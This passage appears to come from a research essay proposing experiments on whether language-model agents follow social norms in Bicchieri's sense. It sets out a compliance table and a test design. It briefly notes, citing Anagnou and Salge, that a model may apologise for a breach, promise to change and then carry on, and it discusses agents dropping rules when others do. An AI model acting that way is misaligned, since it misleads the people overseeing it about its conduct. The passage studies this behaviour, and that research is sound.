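|---|---|---|---|
| Others comply and think one should | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Others comply but see no obligation | Stops | Complies | Complies |
| Others don't comply but think one should | Stops | Stops | Complies |
| Others neither comply nor think one should | Stops | Stops | Complies |

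The second row matters most, because it is the only one where an agent with Bicchieri's kind of preference differs from one that imitates. The researcher would also have to ask the agents to predict what others do and think, to check that the evidence had changed their expectations. The messages must not read like orders, or an agent might comply just because it follows instructions.

The sceptic would be right that the model was reproducing text if the first pattern appeared only with familiar rules and wording. If it also held with new rules, new wording and evidence scattered through ordinary records, the sceptic could not dismiss it just because the model had learned it from people. People learn it from other people too, and Bicchieri's definition does not depend on where a preference came from.

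Running the same test with and without written reasoning would add evidence about the heuristic route. If an agent adjusted to others' expectations when it had to answer at once, that would be a behavior experiments have not yet shown in people.

Whatever the design, the researcher should count what agents do, because a model may, as Anagnou and Salge warn, apologise for a breach, promise to change and then carry on as before. They also suggest replaying the logs of agents already at work, with the means of reward and punishment removed. A researcher could test expectations in a similar way, by replaying a real project in which the records show that the other agents had stopped following a rule, or that the people in charge had stopped caring about it.
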